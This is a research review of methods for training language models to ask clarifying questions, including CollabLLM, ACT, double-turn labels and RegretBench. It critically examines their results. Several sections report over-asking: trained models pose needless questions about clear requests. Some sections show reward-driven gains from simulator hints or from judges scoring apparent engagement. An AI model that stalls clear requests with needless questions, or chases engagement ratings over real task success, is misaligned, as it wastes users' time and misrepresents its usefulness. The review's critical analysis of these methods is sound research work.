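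The fifth row uses a measure like STaR-GATE's, the probability the model assigns to the right answers after the reply. For Llama 3, this worked almost as well as checking whether the final answer was correct, but for Llama 2 it was 5.6 points worse. Checking the answer is probably safer for trivia, but it can't be used for a request like Zara's, which has no single correct answer.

All the systems that could ask a clarifying question used a separate model to answer after the reply, but a chat assistant has to both ask and answer. When Zhang and colleagues merged the two models into one, the best scores fell to 28.7 for Llama 2, 34.6 for Llama 3 and 31.4 for Gemma, still well above the scores for direct answers.

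### Simulated users who know the answer

Asking also helped on questions that had nothing to clarify. Llama 2's score on the unambiguous questions rose from 25.4 with direct answers to 38.3 with double-turn labels, a slightly larger gain than on the ambiguous ones (16.8 to 28.2). The pattern is stronger in the comparison with Starling's ranking:

| Model | Advantage of double-turn labels over Starling, unambiguous questions | Advantage, ambiguous questions |
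|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Gemma | 6.8 | 2.9 |

Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general. Another possible reason is that GPT-4, which simulated the user, was given the target answer and instructed to write a reply that pointed to it without containing it. The researchers counted replies that contained the answer as failures, but this check doesn't catch hints.

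In some of the paper's examples, the simulated user's reply looks like a hint. When the question was when the *Sea of Monsters* movie came out, the trained Llama 2 asked whether the user meant the one released in 2013 or the one released in 2022. The simulated user chose 2013, and the model correctly answered August 7, 2013. The model that answered directly had said 2010. A real person who wanted to know the release date might not have been able to choose. Another question was who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014, and the model asked which individual or organization had won it. GPT-4, simulating the user, replied "The individuals who won", and the model then named both winners instead of one.

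Hints seem to explain part of the gain, but this is an inference from a few printed examples and the scores on unambiguous questions. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often hints occurred. Other examples show real clarification. A user who asks when the queen became queen of England can easily say whether they mean Victoria or Elizabeth II.

If simulated users gave hints, the training method would probably encourage questions that draw them out. A double-turn label rewards whatever question leads to the right answer, whether the reply explained what the user meant or gave part of the answer away. The example questions for SFT may have contributed too. GPT-4 wrote half of them to distinguish between Llama 2's different guesses at the answer, some of which could be wrong. One search query was about whether the Red Army or the White Army won. The example question was whether the user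 meant the Russian Civil War or a specific battle, with "Red Army" as the answer for the war and "White Army" for the battle. A simulated user who expects "Red Army" will choose the war, and that reply lets a model answer correctly even if it had been unsure who won.

Telling the simulator to act as if it didn't know the answer might not be enough. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) examines simulated people who rate products and other items, and warns that facts they shouldn't know can affect their responses. This is hard to check. The simulated people always denied knowing an item when told they had never heard of it, but their denials came from the same simulation the researchers were testing. The paper suggests that similar leaks in conversations could make simulated users too cooperative and make assistants look better than they are.

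A safer approach is to give the simulator only what a real user would know. In STaR-GATE, the role-player knows Zara's background but hasn't seen the reference answer. The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* has the complete version of a shortened request, reveals a missing detail only when the assistant asks for it, and deflects irrelevant or repeated questions. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly makes what the user reveals depend on what the assistant does, because simulated users tend to volunteer details that real people hold back. Even a careful simulator is more helpful than many people, so *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* describes its gains as a likely upper bound.

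### What the comparison with Starling tests

Zhang and colleagues used the Starling reward model to represent ordinary single-turn labels. It ranked the same clarifying questions without access to any replies. Compared with SFT alone, its ranking raised the score by 2.4 points for Llama 2 and 0.7 for Gemma, and lowered it by 0.6 for Llama 3. Double-turn labels scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than Starling's ranking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to identify useful clarifying questions with single-turn labels.

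The result supports that conclusion for this reward model, but the comparison was uneven because the double-turn labels drew on the correct answers to each training question and Starling's judgments did not. Some of the difference may come from this extra information rather than from waiting for the reply.

The comparison also can't show whether single-turn labels teach models to guess, because Starling ranked clarifying questions only against each other, never against answers. Zhu, Frick and colleagues explain in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* that the project used rankings made by GPT-4, so Starling doesn't represent human annotators either.

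### Choosing when to ask

The models with the highest scores asked for clarification on every question, which would be intolerable in a real assistant. The version that could choose whether to ask is closer to what a developer would want. With Llama 2, it asked for clarification on 56% of the questions (an average of 1.56 turns) and scored 24.3.

The model had learned little about which questions people consider ambiguous. Its choices agreed with the human labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a baseline that asked equally often but at random. A model that always asked would have agreed 59.8% of the time, because that share of the test questions was labeled ambiguous.

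Agreement with human labels is an imperfect goal, though, because double-turn labels also depend on whether the model can use the reply. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the model answered directly when the question was unambiguous and its answer would have been correct, and asked otherwise. Llama 2 scored 61.9%, against 55.4% for the random baseline. They also trained a separate model to predict ambiguity and used its predictions to decide when to ask. These agreed with the human labels more often (59.0%) but led to a slightly lower F1 of 23.9. Double-turn labels seem to teach something about when a question will help, but the practical benefit was small. Choosing when to ask raised F1 by 0.9 points from the 23.4 that the same model scored when it asked at random.

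A simple calculation gives a less favorable picture. Suppose a developer kept the model that always asks and the model that always answers, and sent 56% of the questions to the first at random. The expected score would be

0.56 × 32.8 + 0.44 × 21.1 = 27.7,

which is 3.4 points higher than the model that chose for itself. The same calculation gives 31.5 for Llama 3, which actually scored 29.1, and 28.9 for Gemma, which scored 24.6. Since the selective model chose slightly better than chance, its questions, its direct answers or both must have been worse than those of the specialized models. Training one model to do both appears to have cost more than the better choices gained.

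Hints could also help explain the poor choices. If simulated users give hints even when a question is clear, asking will often lead to a better answer there too, and the model will learn from the labels that clear questions are worth asking about. This is also an inference. Researchers could test it by repeating the training with a simulator that knows what the user meant but not the answer.

Later work has also found it easier to teach models what to ask than how much. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training greatly improved models' questions when the researchers fixed the number of questions. With a patient simulated user, the amount of useful information the models recovered rose by about 50 points. But when the trained models could decide when to stop, they asked too few questions and missed information they could have obtained.

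Double-turn labels also cover only a few of an assistant's options. For the question about the highest-paid football player, an answer that named both Ronaldo and Burrow would satisfy four of the five users, as many as question A, without anyone having to reply. The tie-break would then favor answering, but the candidates included no such answer. The model can also ask only one question. The Premier League fan would need a second one, about which league they meant, but question A gets no credit for leading to it because the labeling stops after the first reply.

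## What changes when training looks several turns ahead?

Double-turn labels extend only one reply ahead, and they treat a wrong guess as final even though a real user might correct it. Later methods simulate more of the conversation before scoring a response. The best known, CollabLLM, also lets the assistant do more than ask or answer, such as offer a partial draft.

### Asking and answering on the same turn

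Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify*, introduced Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT). It needs example conversations in which the assistant sometimes asks for clarification and sometimes answers, but it can work with as few as 50 of them. Training goes as follows:

1. For each assistant turn, the message from the example conversation becomes the preferred response. Gemini Ultra writes a rejected one that does the opposite, answering if the original asked and asking if it answered.
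2. The model being trained writes its own response to the same turn.
3. If this response makes the wrong choice between asking and answering, it replaces the rejected response.
4. If it makes the right choice, the conversation continues. A simulated user replies to any question, and the model responds until it gives an answer.
5. If the final answer is right, the whole simulated exchange becomes the preferred response. If it is wrong, the exchange becomes the rejected one.
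6. DPO updates the model on this pair, and the updated model writes the next responses.

In one example, a database user asks for information about airports related to the Robinson R-22 aircraft, but wants the average number of passengers. A model that immediately writes a database query is wrong not to ask what information they need. If a model does ask, is told "average" and then queries the maximum, its exchange still becomes the rejected response, even though asking was right. ACT therefore penalizes models that ask and then misuse the reply, as Su and Healey's models often did.

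The main test used PACIFIC, a set of conversations about companies' financial tables. The results table shows F1 scores, out of 100, after training on 50 conversations. The first score measures how well the model chose between asking and answering, and the others measure how closely its final answers matched the correct ones.

| Training method | Choice between asking and answering | Final answers, all conversations | Final answers after a question |
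|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| ACT without simulated conversations | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

Simulating the conversation raised the model's score for choosing when to ask by less than a point. It raised the score for answers that followed a question by seven points, so looking ahead seems to have mainly taught the model to use replies. The last column is an imperfect comparison because each model was scored only on the conversations in which it chose to ask. Across all conversations, ACT's final answers scored only 0.6 points higher than SFT's. With 250 training conversations, the gain was 2.4 points.

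ACT's advantage over SFT also depended on the amount of training data. On AmbigSQL, the database task, a model trained on 50 conversations produced a query with the right result 43.6% of the time with ACT and 21.9% with SFT. With 250 conversations, ACT reached 52.3% and SFT 51.0%, and SFT on all 14,000 reached 63.1%. On Abg-CoQA, which has questions about short passages, ACT produced better final answers than SFT, but with 100 or more training conversations it was no better at choosing when to ask. Abg-CoQA's human labels are unreliable, since annotators barely agreed on which questions were ambiguous (an agreement score of 0.26).

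ACT copies the timing of questions in its example conversations rather than learning for itself when a question is worthwhile. Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this timing is right. They also had Gemini label the assistant's messages as questions or answers. These labels worked nearly as well as human ones, but the timing of the questions still came from the original conversations.

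One of their comparisons bears on whether preference training makes a model reluctant to ask. Their main model was Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B trained on UltraChat and then on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Shaikh and colleagues used the same two datasets. After ACT, Zephyr chose between asking and answering better than the original Mistral did after the same training (82.2 against 75.7). Zephyr had also been trained on UltraChat, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference pairs. Still, 50 conversations were enough to overcome much of any tendency to guess that Zephyr had learned from those pairs.

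### CollabLLM's reward

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did without examples of when to ask. Their method samples several possible responses, simulates what would happen after each one, and trains the model towards those that lead to better conversations. The score for a response is the multiturn-aware reward:

MR(m | h, g) = the average, over possible futures f, of R(h, m, f | g).

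Here h is the conversation so far, m is the response, g is the user's goal and R scores the conversation as a whole. In Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, a blog post about the method, the researchers describe the calculation simply as averaging the scores of the sampled conversations. Each conversation's score has three parts:

R = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's rating.

The measure of task success varies by task. For a mathematics problem, it is whether the final answer is correct. The second term penalizes demands on the user's time by counting tokens, which are words and parts of words, up to a maximum penalty of 1. The judge, another language model, rates the conversation from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement. The researchers set λ, the penalty per token, at 0.0005 for coding and mathematics, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 2,000 tokens. For documents, they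 set it at 0.0001, so the penalty reaches its maximum at 10,000 tokens.

Suppose a user leaves a condition out of a mathematics problem and the assistant guesses it. In one simulated future, the user notices the mistake and the assistant gets the right answer after 1,600 tokens. The judge rates this conversation 0.5, so it scores 1 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.7. In the other two, nobody notices, and each conversation scores 0 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4 after 1,800 tokens. The guess scores the average of the three, about −0.03. If asking first leads to the right answer in all three futures, after 1,200 tokens and with a rating of 0.8, asking scores 1 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.2.

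This comparison is fairer than the one behind a double-turn label because the simulated user can correct a guess. Asking a question has to work better than guessing and then fixing the mistake, which is the choice a chat assistant faces. The reward also applies to any response, so it can be used to compare a bare question, a finished draft, and a draft with two questions at the end.

### Simulating the future

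Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues limited each simulation to a window of w turns, where a turn is one message from the user and one from the assistant. They chose a window of two and simulated three futures for each response, so scoring one response can take six more turns of conversation.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, with instructions to start with vague requests, put in little effort, mention personal preferences and occasionally make mistakes. In the writing task, it also received the finished article that the user supposedly wanted, with an instruction not to copy it. A real user has no such article to consult. The researchers measured success by similarity to that article, so any of its wording that the simulator revealed could have raised the score.

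The researchers created training data by having GPT-4o play the assistant. At each turn, they ranked its responses by multiturn-aware reward and continued the conversation from the best one. They then trained four versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one with SFT on the best responses and another with DPO on pairs of better and worse responses ("offline DPO"). They made the other two by training the SFT model further with PPO and the offline DPO model with another round of DPO ("online DPO").

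In the second pair, Llama took part in the simulations, so the reward reflected its own ability to use the replies. A reward calculated with GPT-4o as the assistant may favor a question whose answer would not help Llama.

### The tokenizer example

One coding request shows how the choice of reward can change which response scores highest. The user wants a function that uses the Python library NLTK to tokenize a text file, that is, split it into units such as words. The request gives the function's name and input but leaves other details open.

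The plain Llama model writes the code immediately. It also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the"), which the user never asked for. The simulated user later objects, but the final code still removes stopwords and fails. CollabLLM instead asks which tokenizer the user prefers, how to handle errors and whether NLTK is installed, and its final code passes every test.

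Wu and colleagues scored the two first responses in several ways:

| Reward | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| A language model's rating of the response's helpfulness | The code |
| Immediate task success | Neither, since the code is wrong and the questions contain no code |
| Immediate task success, length and interactivity | The questions, slightly |
| Multiturn-aware reward | The questions, by a wide margin when w is 2 or 3 |

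The helpfulness judge made the mistake that the argument about single-turn labels predicts. Its instructions were to assess only the current response and to consider whether that response gave the user enough useful information. By that standard, code that looks complete rates higher than a list of questions. This is a single example with a language model as judge, so it doesn't show how often human annotators would make the same choice.

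### Results on documents, code and mathematics

Wu and colleagues tested the models on 100 articles, 600 coding problems and 200 difficult mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini again played the user. They compared CollabLLM with plain Llama and with Llama prompted to ask clarifying questions and be proactive. BLEU measures how closely a document's wording matches the target article. Interactivity is a rating by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All scores are out of 100.

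| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Coding (passed) | Mathematics (correct) | Interactivity (documents, coding, mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46, 22, 44 |
| Prompted | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62, 34, 46 |
| CollabLLM, SFT | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 68, 42, 58 |
| CollabLLM, PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78, 41, 52 |
| CollabLLM, offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 | 82, 47, 50 |
| CollabLLM, online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92, 52, 60 |

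The paper reports average improvements of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity over the best baselines. These are relative gains for the online DPO model, and the first sounds larger than it is. In mathematics, the prompted model solved 25 problems (12.5%) and the online DPO model solved 33 (16.5%). In coding, the online DPO model passed about 12 more problems out of 600. Differences of this size could be due to chance on either task alone, but every trained version beat the prompted model on all three tasks. The interactivity figure is slightly too high because its mathematics component seems to use the plain model's rating of 44 as the baseline instead of the prompted model's 46. With the better baseline, the average is about 44%.

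The online DPO model also wrote 8% to 18% fewer tokens per conversation than the prompted model, so its questions didn't make users read more overall.

Interactivity is a less independent measure than the others because the reward already includes something very similar, a judge's rating of engagement. The test judge gives top marks to an assistant that, among other things, "asks all relevant questions". A model trained on that reward should do well on the test whether or not its questions are useful.

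The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much each part of the reward improved between the prompted model and online DPO, assuming the training judge's ratings would be similar to the test judge's.

| Task | Gain from task success | Gain from shorter conversations | Gain from interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coding | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.04 | 0 | 0.14 |

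The mathematics conversations averaged more than 2,000 tokens before and after training, so the penalty would have been at its maximum both times. On this estimate, interactivity accounts for the largest share of the gain in all three tasks, and for nearly all of it in the document task. Training seems to have changed how the model talks to users more than how well it completes their tasks.

### Does looking further ahead help?

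Wu and colleagues tested the window by training models for the document task with w set to 1, 2 and 3. They compared these with models trained on three immediate rewards, including one that scored task success, length and interactivity without simulating any future turns. The models trained on immediate rewards did worse. Larger windows generally led to better documents and shorter conversations, and a window of two gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

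The immediate version with all three parts is the most informative comparison. It also rewards interactivity, so the interactivity reward alone can't explain why looking ahead did better. But the researchers didn't test a reward that looks ahead without the judge's rating, so their experiment can't show how many of CollabLLM's questions come from looking ahead and how many come from being rewarded for seeming engaged.

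Simulation takes a lot of compute, so others have looked for a way to reward individual turns with less of it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, run each conversation to its end and score it once. They train a second model to estimate how much each of the assistant's responses contributed, and in one version they divide the final score among the turns in those proportions. In a mathematics tutoring example, the first response, which dealt with missing information, consistently received the largest share from the twentieth training step onwards. The method doesn't need extra simulations from every turn, but it has to infer a response's value from how complete conversations turned out, whereas CollabLLM tries alternative responses from the same point.

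### Dependence on the simulated user

CollabLLM's simulated users know what they want and can explain it if asked. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that many people can't. Someone who asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone" may not be able to answer "What type of unique tone do you want?" but may realize what they want after reading a draft that is too emotional.

Their simulated user therefore starts with a few broad preferences and discovers more specific ones when the assistant mentions or demonstrates them. The assistant earns one point for each preference the user discovers, minus a penalty of up to one point for a long response. In tests with these users, CollabLLM did comparatively badly because it mostly asked questions they couldn't answer. This is partly a result of the simulator's design, since its users can't express preferences they haven't discovered.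 Still, it shows that CollabLLM's frequent questions suit a particular kind of user, and showing a few options may work better for others.

A model can also adapt too closely to a simulator's way of talking. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small Qwen model with different simulated users. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, which is the usual approach. Another was trained on real users' messages from WildChat. A judge scored the resulting conversations out of 100.

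| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real messages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the user based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 |

With the role-playing user, the two trained assistants look equally good. They differ only when the user behaves more like a real person, for example by withholding information or being ambiguous. Real people chose the assistant trained with the role-playing user over the original in just 50.6% of comparisons. The experiment rewarded overall quality and didn't measure clarifying questions separately, but CollabLLM used the same kind of simulator for both training and testing.

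### Rewarding questions with a checklist

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) reward questions more directly. They take exam-style questions with known answers and have a language model remove or blur important details and write a checklist of what is missing. In one example, the original task is to use a heart tracing to diagnose a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain. The shortened version says only that a patient has chest pain. The checklist includes his age, medical history, the sudden onset and the details of the tracing.

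During training, another model acts as both judge and user. It reveals only the details the assistant asks for and gives these rewards:

| What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | 1.0 |
| Finishes with the right answer | 1.0 |
| Finishes with a wrong answer | −1.0 |
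| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

This method rewards a question as soon as it targets a missing detail and rewards the final answer separately, whereas CollabLLM values a question by simulating what it leads to. Rewarding the question immediately gives the model much clearer guidance about what to ask, but it requires knowing which details are missing, and no one knows that for an ordinary user's request.

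The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On questions with missing details in AskBench, the researchers' own benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of answers it gave only after obtaining every missing detail rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained every detail only 12.4% of the time but still answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, which suggests that a strong model can often answer correctly without every detail.

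Much of the gain in accuracy may not come from asking, because the trained model also did better on complete questions. Its average accuracy on the four exams behind the benchmark rose from about 56% to 74%, and its accuracy on the medical questions rose from 65.3% to 93.6%. The average gain of 18 or 19 points is about two thirds of the 28-point gain on the shortened questions. Still, the trained model seems to have learned to recover missing information. It got 83% as many shortened questions right as complete ones, compared with 60% for the original model.

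Every training request had something missing, so the model had no reason to learn when to answer immediately. On IN3, a separate set of tasks that includes some clear ones, the original model always answered the clear tasks directly, while the trained model did so only 62.5% of the time. The test may include very few clear tasks, since all the reported percentages for them are multiples of 12.5%. Zhao and colleagues describe the change as a more conservative bias that developers could adjust to suit the drawbacks of asking.

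### Stopping to ask in the middle of reasoning

If a request is missing information, a reasoning model may make an assumption and then write thousands of words based on it. In *Reasoning While Asking*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model to pause, ask the user a question and continue using the user's answer.

They first collected reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and found the steps where the model had been least certain of its next words. GPT-4o-mini inserted a question and a user's reply at those points. The researchers used 4,000 of the resulting examples for SFT on a smaller reasoning model with seven billion parameters. They then trained it further with GRPO and a simulated user, using this reward:

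- A wrong answer earns nothing, however good the questions were.
- A right answer without a question earns a base score, S.
- A right answer after n questions earns S + S × H × (5 − n)/4, where H is a judge's rating of the questions' helpfulness from 0 to 1.

Unlike CollabLLM, which adds its interactivity rating even when a conversation fails, this reward gives an assistant nothing for pleasant but fruitless questions. But it still rewards asking more than it should. One question with a perfect helpfulness rating doubles the reward for a right answer, and the formula reduces the bonus only from the second question onwards. A direct answer earns at most the base score, although the paper presents the reward as encouraging direct answers to clear requests. Only the judge can discourage a needless question, by giving it no credit for helpfulness.

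The researchers tested the model on new selections of CollabLLM's three kinds of task:

| Model | Mathematics (correct) | Coding (passed) | Documents (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 15.2 | 9.1 | 34.9 |
| After SFT, with a simulated user | 9.7 | 9.1 | 24.8 |
| After SFT and GRPO, answering its own questions | 20.8 | 10.9 | 41.1 |
| After SFT and GRPO, with a simulated user | 32.7 | 22.9 | 41.4 |
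| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, prompted to ask | 22.9 | 19.7 | 7.1 |
| CollabLLM, run again for this comparison | 16.2 | 10.2 | 28.0 |

SFT alone taught the model to ask questions but not to use the answers. In one mathematics problem, it asked for a missing equation, received it, and then again said that the user hadn't given one. GRPO fixed this. The third and fourth rows show that the user's replies account for most of the improvement over the original model in mathematics and coding, but almost none in document editing, where the gain must come from something else the model learned.

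CollabLLM scored below even the plain Qwen2.5-Math model in mathematics and coding (21.3% and 15.5%). This is weak evidence against its training method, because Wu and colleagues built it on Llama 3.1 8B, while Qwen2.5-Math is specialized for mathematics. The document scores aren't comparable either. Chen, Jiang and colleagues scored only the final document for their own model, but averaged BLEU over the whole conversation for CollabLLM and the other multi-turn models, so asking a question would have lowered those models' scores.

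They ran the kind of test that CollabLLM lacks, training the model without the extra reward for questions. Math accuracy fell from 32.7% to 27.5%, so rewarding helpful questions seems to improve results as well as how the conversation looks. When they rewarded helpfulness without reducing the reward for extra questions, the model took 2.63 turns to finish instead of 1.80, which they interpret as over-asking.

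Some of the model's other gains seem to come from hints given by the simulated user, as in earlier experiments. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the model's accuracy rose from 19.8% to 25.6% when it was trained with a weak simulated user, and to 45.5% when GPT-4o-mini played the user. GPT-4o-mini could answer 81.4% of the questions by itself, so the extra accuracy probably came more from what the simulated user knew than from clarification.

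The model also asked unnecessary questions. On Abg-CoQA, it asked for clarification on 29.5% of the clear questions, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o. It asked on 49.5% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o.

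## Why do models start asking too often, and how is that controlled?

Prompting or training a model to ask more questions often makes it ask needless ones too. It may ask about a request that was already clear, or keep asking after the user has said enough. Most methods for reducing such questions penalize asking, but the right penalty is hard to know, and one that is too high makes the model guess again.

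### Prompts that raise the rate but not the aim

Prompting a model to ask questions can make it ask too many. Shaikh and colleagues found this when they tried a prompt on GPT-3.5 in the emotional support conversations. They had examined 160 messages in which a human supporter used a grounding act and the model didn't, and they wrote the prompt to correct the errors they found. It told the model to ask clarifying questions when necessary, continue the conversation with follow-up questions, and show empathy through acknowledgements. The model then asked follow-up questions more often than people do, which the researchers call "overeager grounding".

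They also say that agreement with people about when to ask barely improved, but for follow-up questions kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.26, and two counselors scored only 0.36 with each other. The reported rates and kappas imply that in every 100 messages, the unprompted model asked roughly 11 follow-up questions, 5 of them where the person had asked one too. With the prompt it asked roughly 42, and 18 matched. Kappa rose because the model now covered most of the roughly 28 moments when people asked. But its questions at other moments rose from about 6 to 24, and the share that matched fell slightly, from 47% to 42%, so the prompt made the model ask more often without making it any better at choosing when.

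For clarifying questions, kappa fell to −0.02, which the paper describes as significantly worse than chance. The result is less bad than that description suggests, because the model asked only about a dozen clarifying questions, and random timing would have matched a person's less than once on average. With no matches at all, kappa would be about −0.02.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found a clearer failure on the PACIFIC dataset of conversations about financial tables. When a prompt let Qwen2.5 7B choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the ambiguous ones. When a prompt made it ask before every answer, its final answers had an F1 score of 18 out of 100, compared with 31 when it answered immediately.

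Asking every time can work better than never asking. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shop game, asking exactly one question in every episode scored 0.684, compared with 0.584 for never asking. The order would reverse if the penalty for each question were more than 0.2 instead of 0.1. A prompt that had the model reason about ambiguity before deciding whether to ask scored lower than either, at 0.518. With that prompt, the model asked questions about 79% of the clear references.

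### The same overshoot after training

Wu and colleagues tested whether CollabLLM's behavior carries over to a task it wasn't trained on. They took the version trained on coding conversations with online DPO and gave it the questions about short passages in Abg-CoQA.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 16.3% | 90.4% |
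| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the collaborative behavior generalizes well, because CollabLLM has the highest average of the two columns. That average treats ambiguous and clear questions as equally common. What the change would mean for an assistant's users depends on the actual mix, as these calculations for 100 requests show:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
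| **10 of 100 requests ambiguous** | | |
| Questions about ambiguous requests | 2 | 5 |
| Questions about clear requests | 9 | 25 |
| Right choices in total | 83 | 70 |
| **50 of 100 requests ambiguous** | | |
| Questions about ambiguous requests | 8 | 26 |
| Questions about clear requests | 5 | 14 |
| Right choices in total | 53 | 63 |

Training roughly tripled the number of questions, both with 10 ambiguous requests and with 50. The share of questions that were needless barely changed, going from 84% to 82% with 10 ambiguous requests and from 37% to 34% with 50. If a needless question is as bad as a missing one, CollabLLM makes the right choice more often than Llama only when at least a third of requests are ambiguous.

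A needless question is usually the smaller mistake, however. Suppose, as in the first section, that each ambiguous request has two equally likely readings and the reply settles which one the user meant. Asking about an ambiguous request then gains 1 − c compared with guessing, and asking about a clear one loses c. With 10 ambiguous requests in 100, CollabLLM asks about 3.7 more of them than Llama does, and about 16.3 more of the clear ones. The extra questions are worth having if

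3.7 × (1 − c) > 16.3 × c,

which is true as long as c is below about 0.18. At c = 0.1, the model that asks 25 needless questions is the better assistant. At c = 0.5, it is much the worse one. The calculation is generous to CollabLLM, because it assumes that every question about an ambiguous request is well aimed and that the model uses the reply.

The reasoning model that Chen, Jiang and colleagues trained to pause and ask got almost the same result on Abg-CoQA, even though they used a different method and starting model. The cause is therefore probably not specific to CollabLLM.

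### Why questions spread to clear requests

One likely cause is that the training reward penalizes questions too lightly. With CollabLLM's per-token penalty, a 100-token question and reply lower the reward by 0.05 in a coding conversation and 0.01 in one about a document. If the exchange raises the judge's engagement rating by more than that, it increases the total reward even if the finished work is no better. In a long conversation, another question may add no penalty, because the penalty for length has a maximum. Double-turn labels penalize a question only by preferring the direct answer in a tie.

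The mix of requests in the training data matters too. Consider a model that can't tell ambiguous requests from clear ones, so that it has to treat them all alike. Under the same assumptions as before, asking every time is worth 1 − c per request. Never asking is worth 1 − a, where a is the share of requests that are ambiguous. Training will therefore push the model to ask every time if

a > c.

At c = 0.1, slightly more than one ambiguous request in ten is enough. Actual models can partly tell ambiguous requests from clear ones, so the effect is less extreme, but the model that Zhang and colleagues trained with double-turn labels was barely better than chance at this. Training sets for clarification also tend to have many more ambiguous requests than one in ten. CollabLLM's simulated users had instructions to start with vague requests, and every request in the checklist training by Zhao,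 Fang and Cheng lacked something. In the three datasets that Li and colleagues used, 16%, 22% and 79% of the questions were ambiguous.

A third cause is that a single model both decides whether to ask and writes the question. Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that correcting a bad decision then changes the same weights that produce the wording. The usual form of GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every word of a conversation the same credit. If a conversation with one useful question and one redundant one ends well, training reinforces both.

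### Scoring the whole conversation

A benchmark can charge for questions even if a model's training didn't. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduced RegretBench, which gives a model an ambiguous request and hides which of several meanings the user intends. The model asks whatever it likes, up to five times. The software matches each question to one of the details that distinguish the meanings, such as whether a contestant is a man or a woman, and GPT-5 Nano replies as the user. The score is

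reward = 1 if the model identifies the right meaning (otherwise 0) − λ × tokens the assistant writes − penalties.

Here λ is a fixed deduction per token. The penalties apply to behavior such as asking questions that don't bear on any of the meanings, asking questions after the meaning is settled, and failing to answer before the turns run out.

Regret is the reward of a reference planner minus the reward of the model. Normalized regret divides this by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer. A value of 0 means that the model did as well as the planner, 1 means that it did no better than answering immediately, and anything above 1 means that it did worse. These are some of the results on factual questions:

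| Model | Identified the right meaning | Questions asked | Reward | Normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.002 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout identified the right meaning equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions, and the penalty for those questions cancelled almost all of what it gained by asking. K2-V2 hardly ever asked and was usually wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 came closest to a good balance, though even they gained less than half as much as the planner did over answering immediately. The planner works from a list of possible meanings that the models aren't given, which helps it.

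K2-Think V2's score looks like the result of extreme over-asking, but most of the loss comes from length. Token costs took 4.58 from its reward and penalties only 0.48. It wrote about 17 times as much per message as GPT-4.1. If its messages had been as short as GPT-4.1's, its reward would have been about zero, which is still the lowest of any model tested. (The published components for the two K2 models don't quite add up to their rewards, but the differences are too small to change their ranking.)

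Models also ask more when the user is unhelpful. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked a cooperative simulated user 1.07 questions on average, a vague one 1.98, and one who contradicted earlier replies 2.33. Even with the extra questions, its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Llama 4 Maverick went from 1.63 questions to 2.47 and was right about as often. Users who find questions hard to answer may therefore be asked the most questions.

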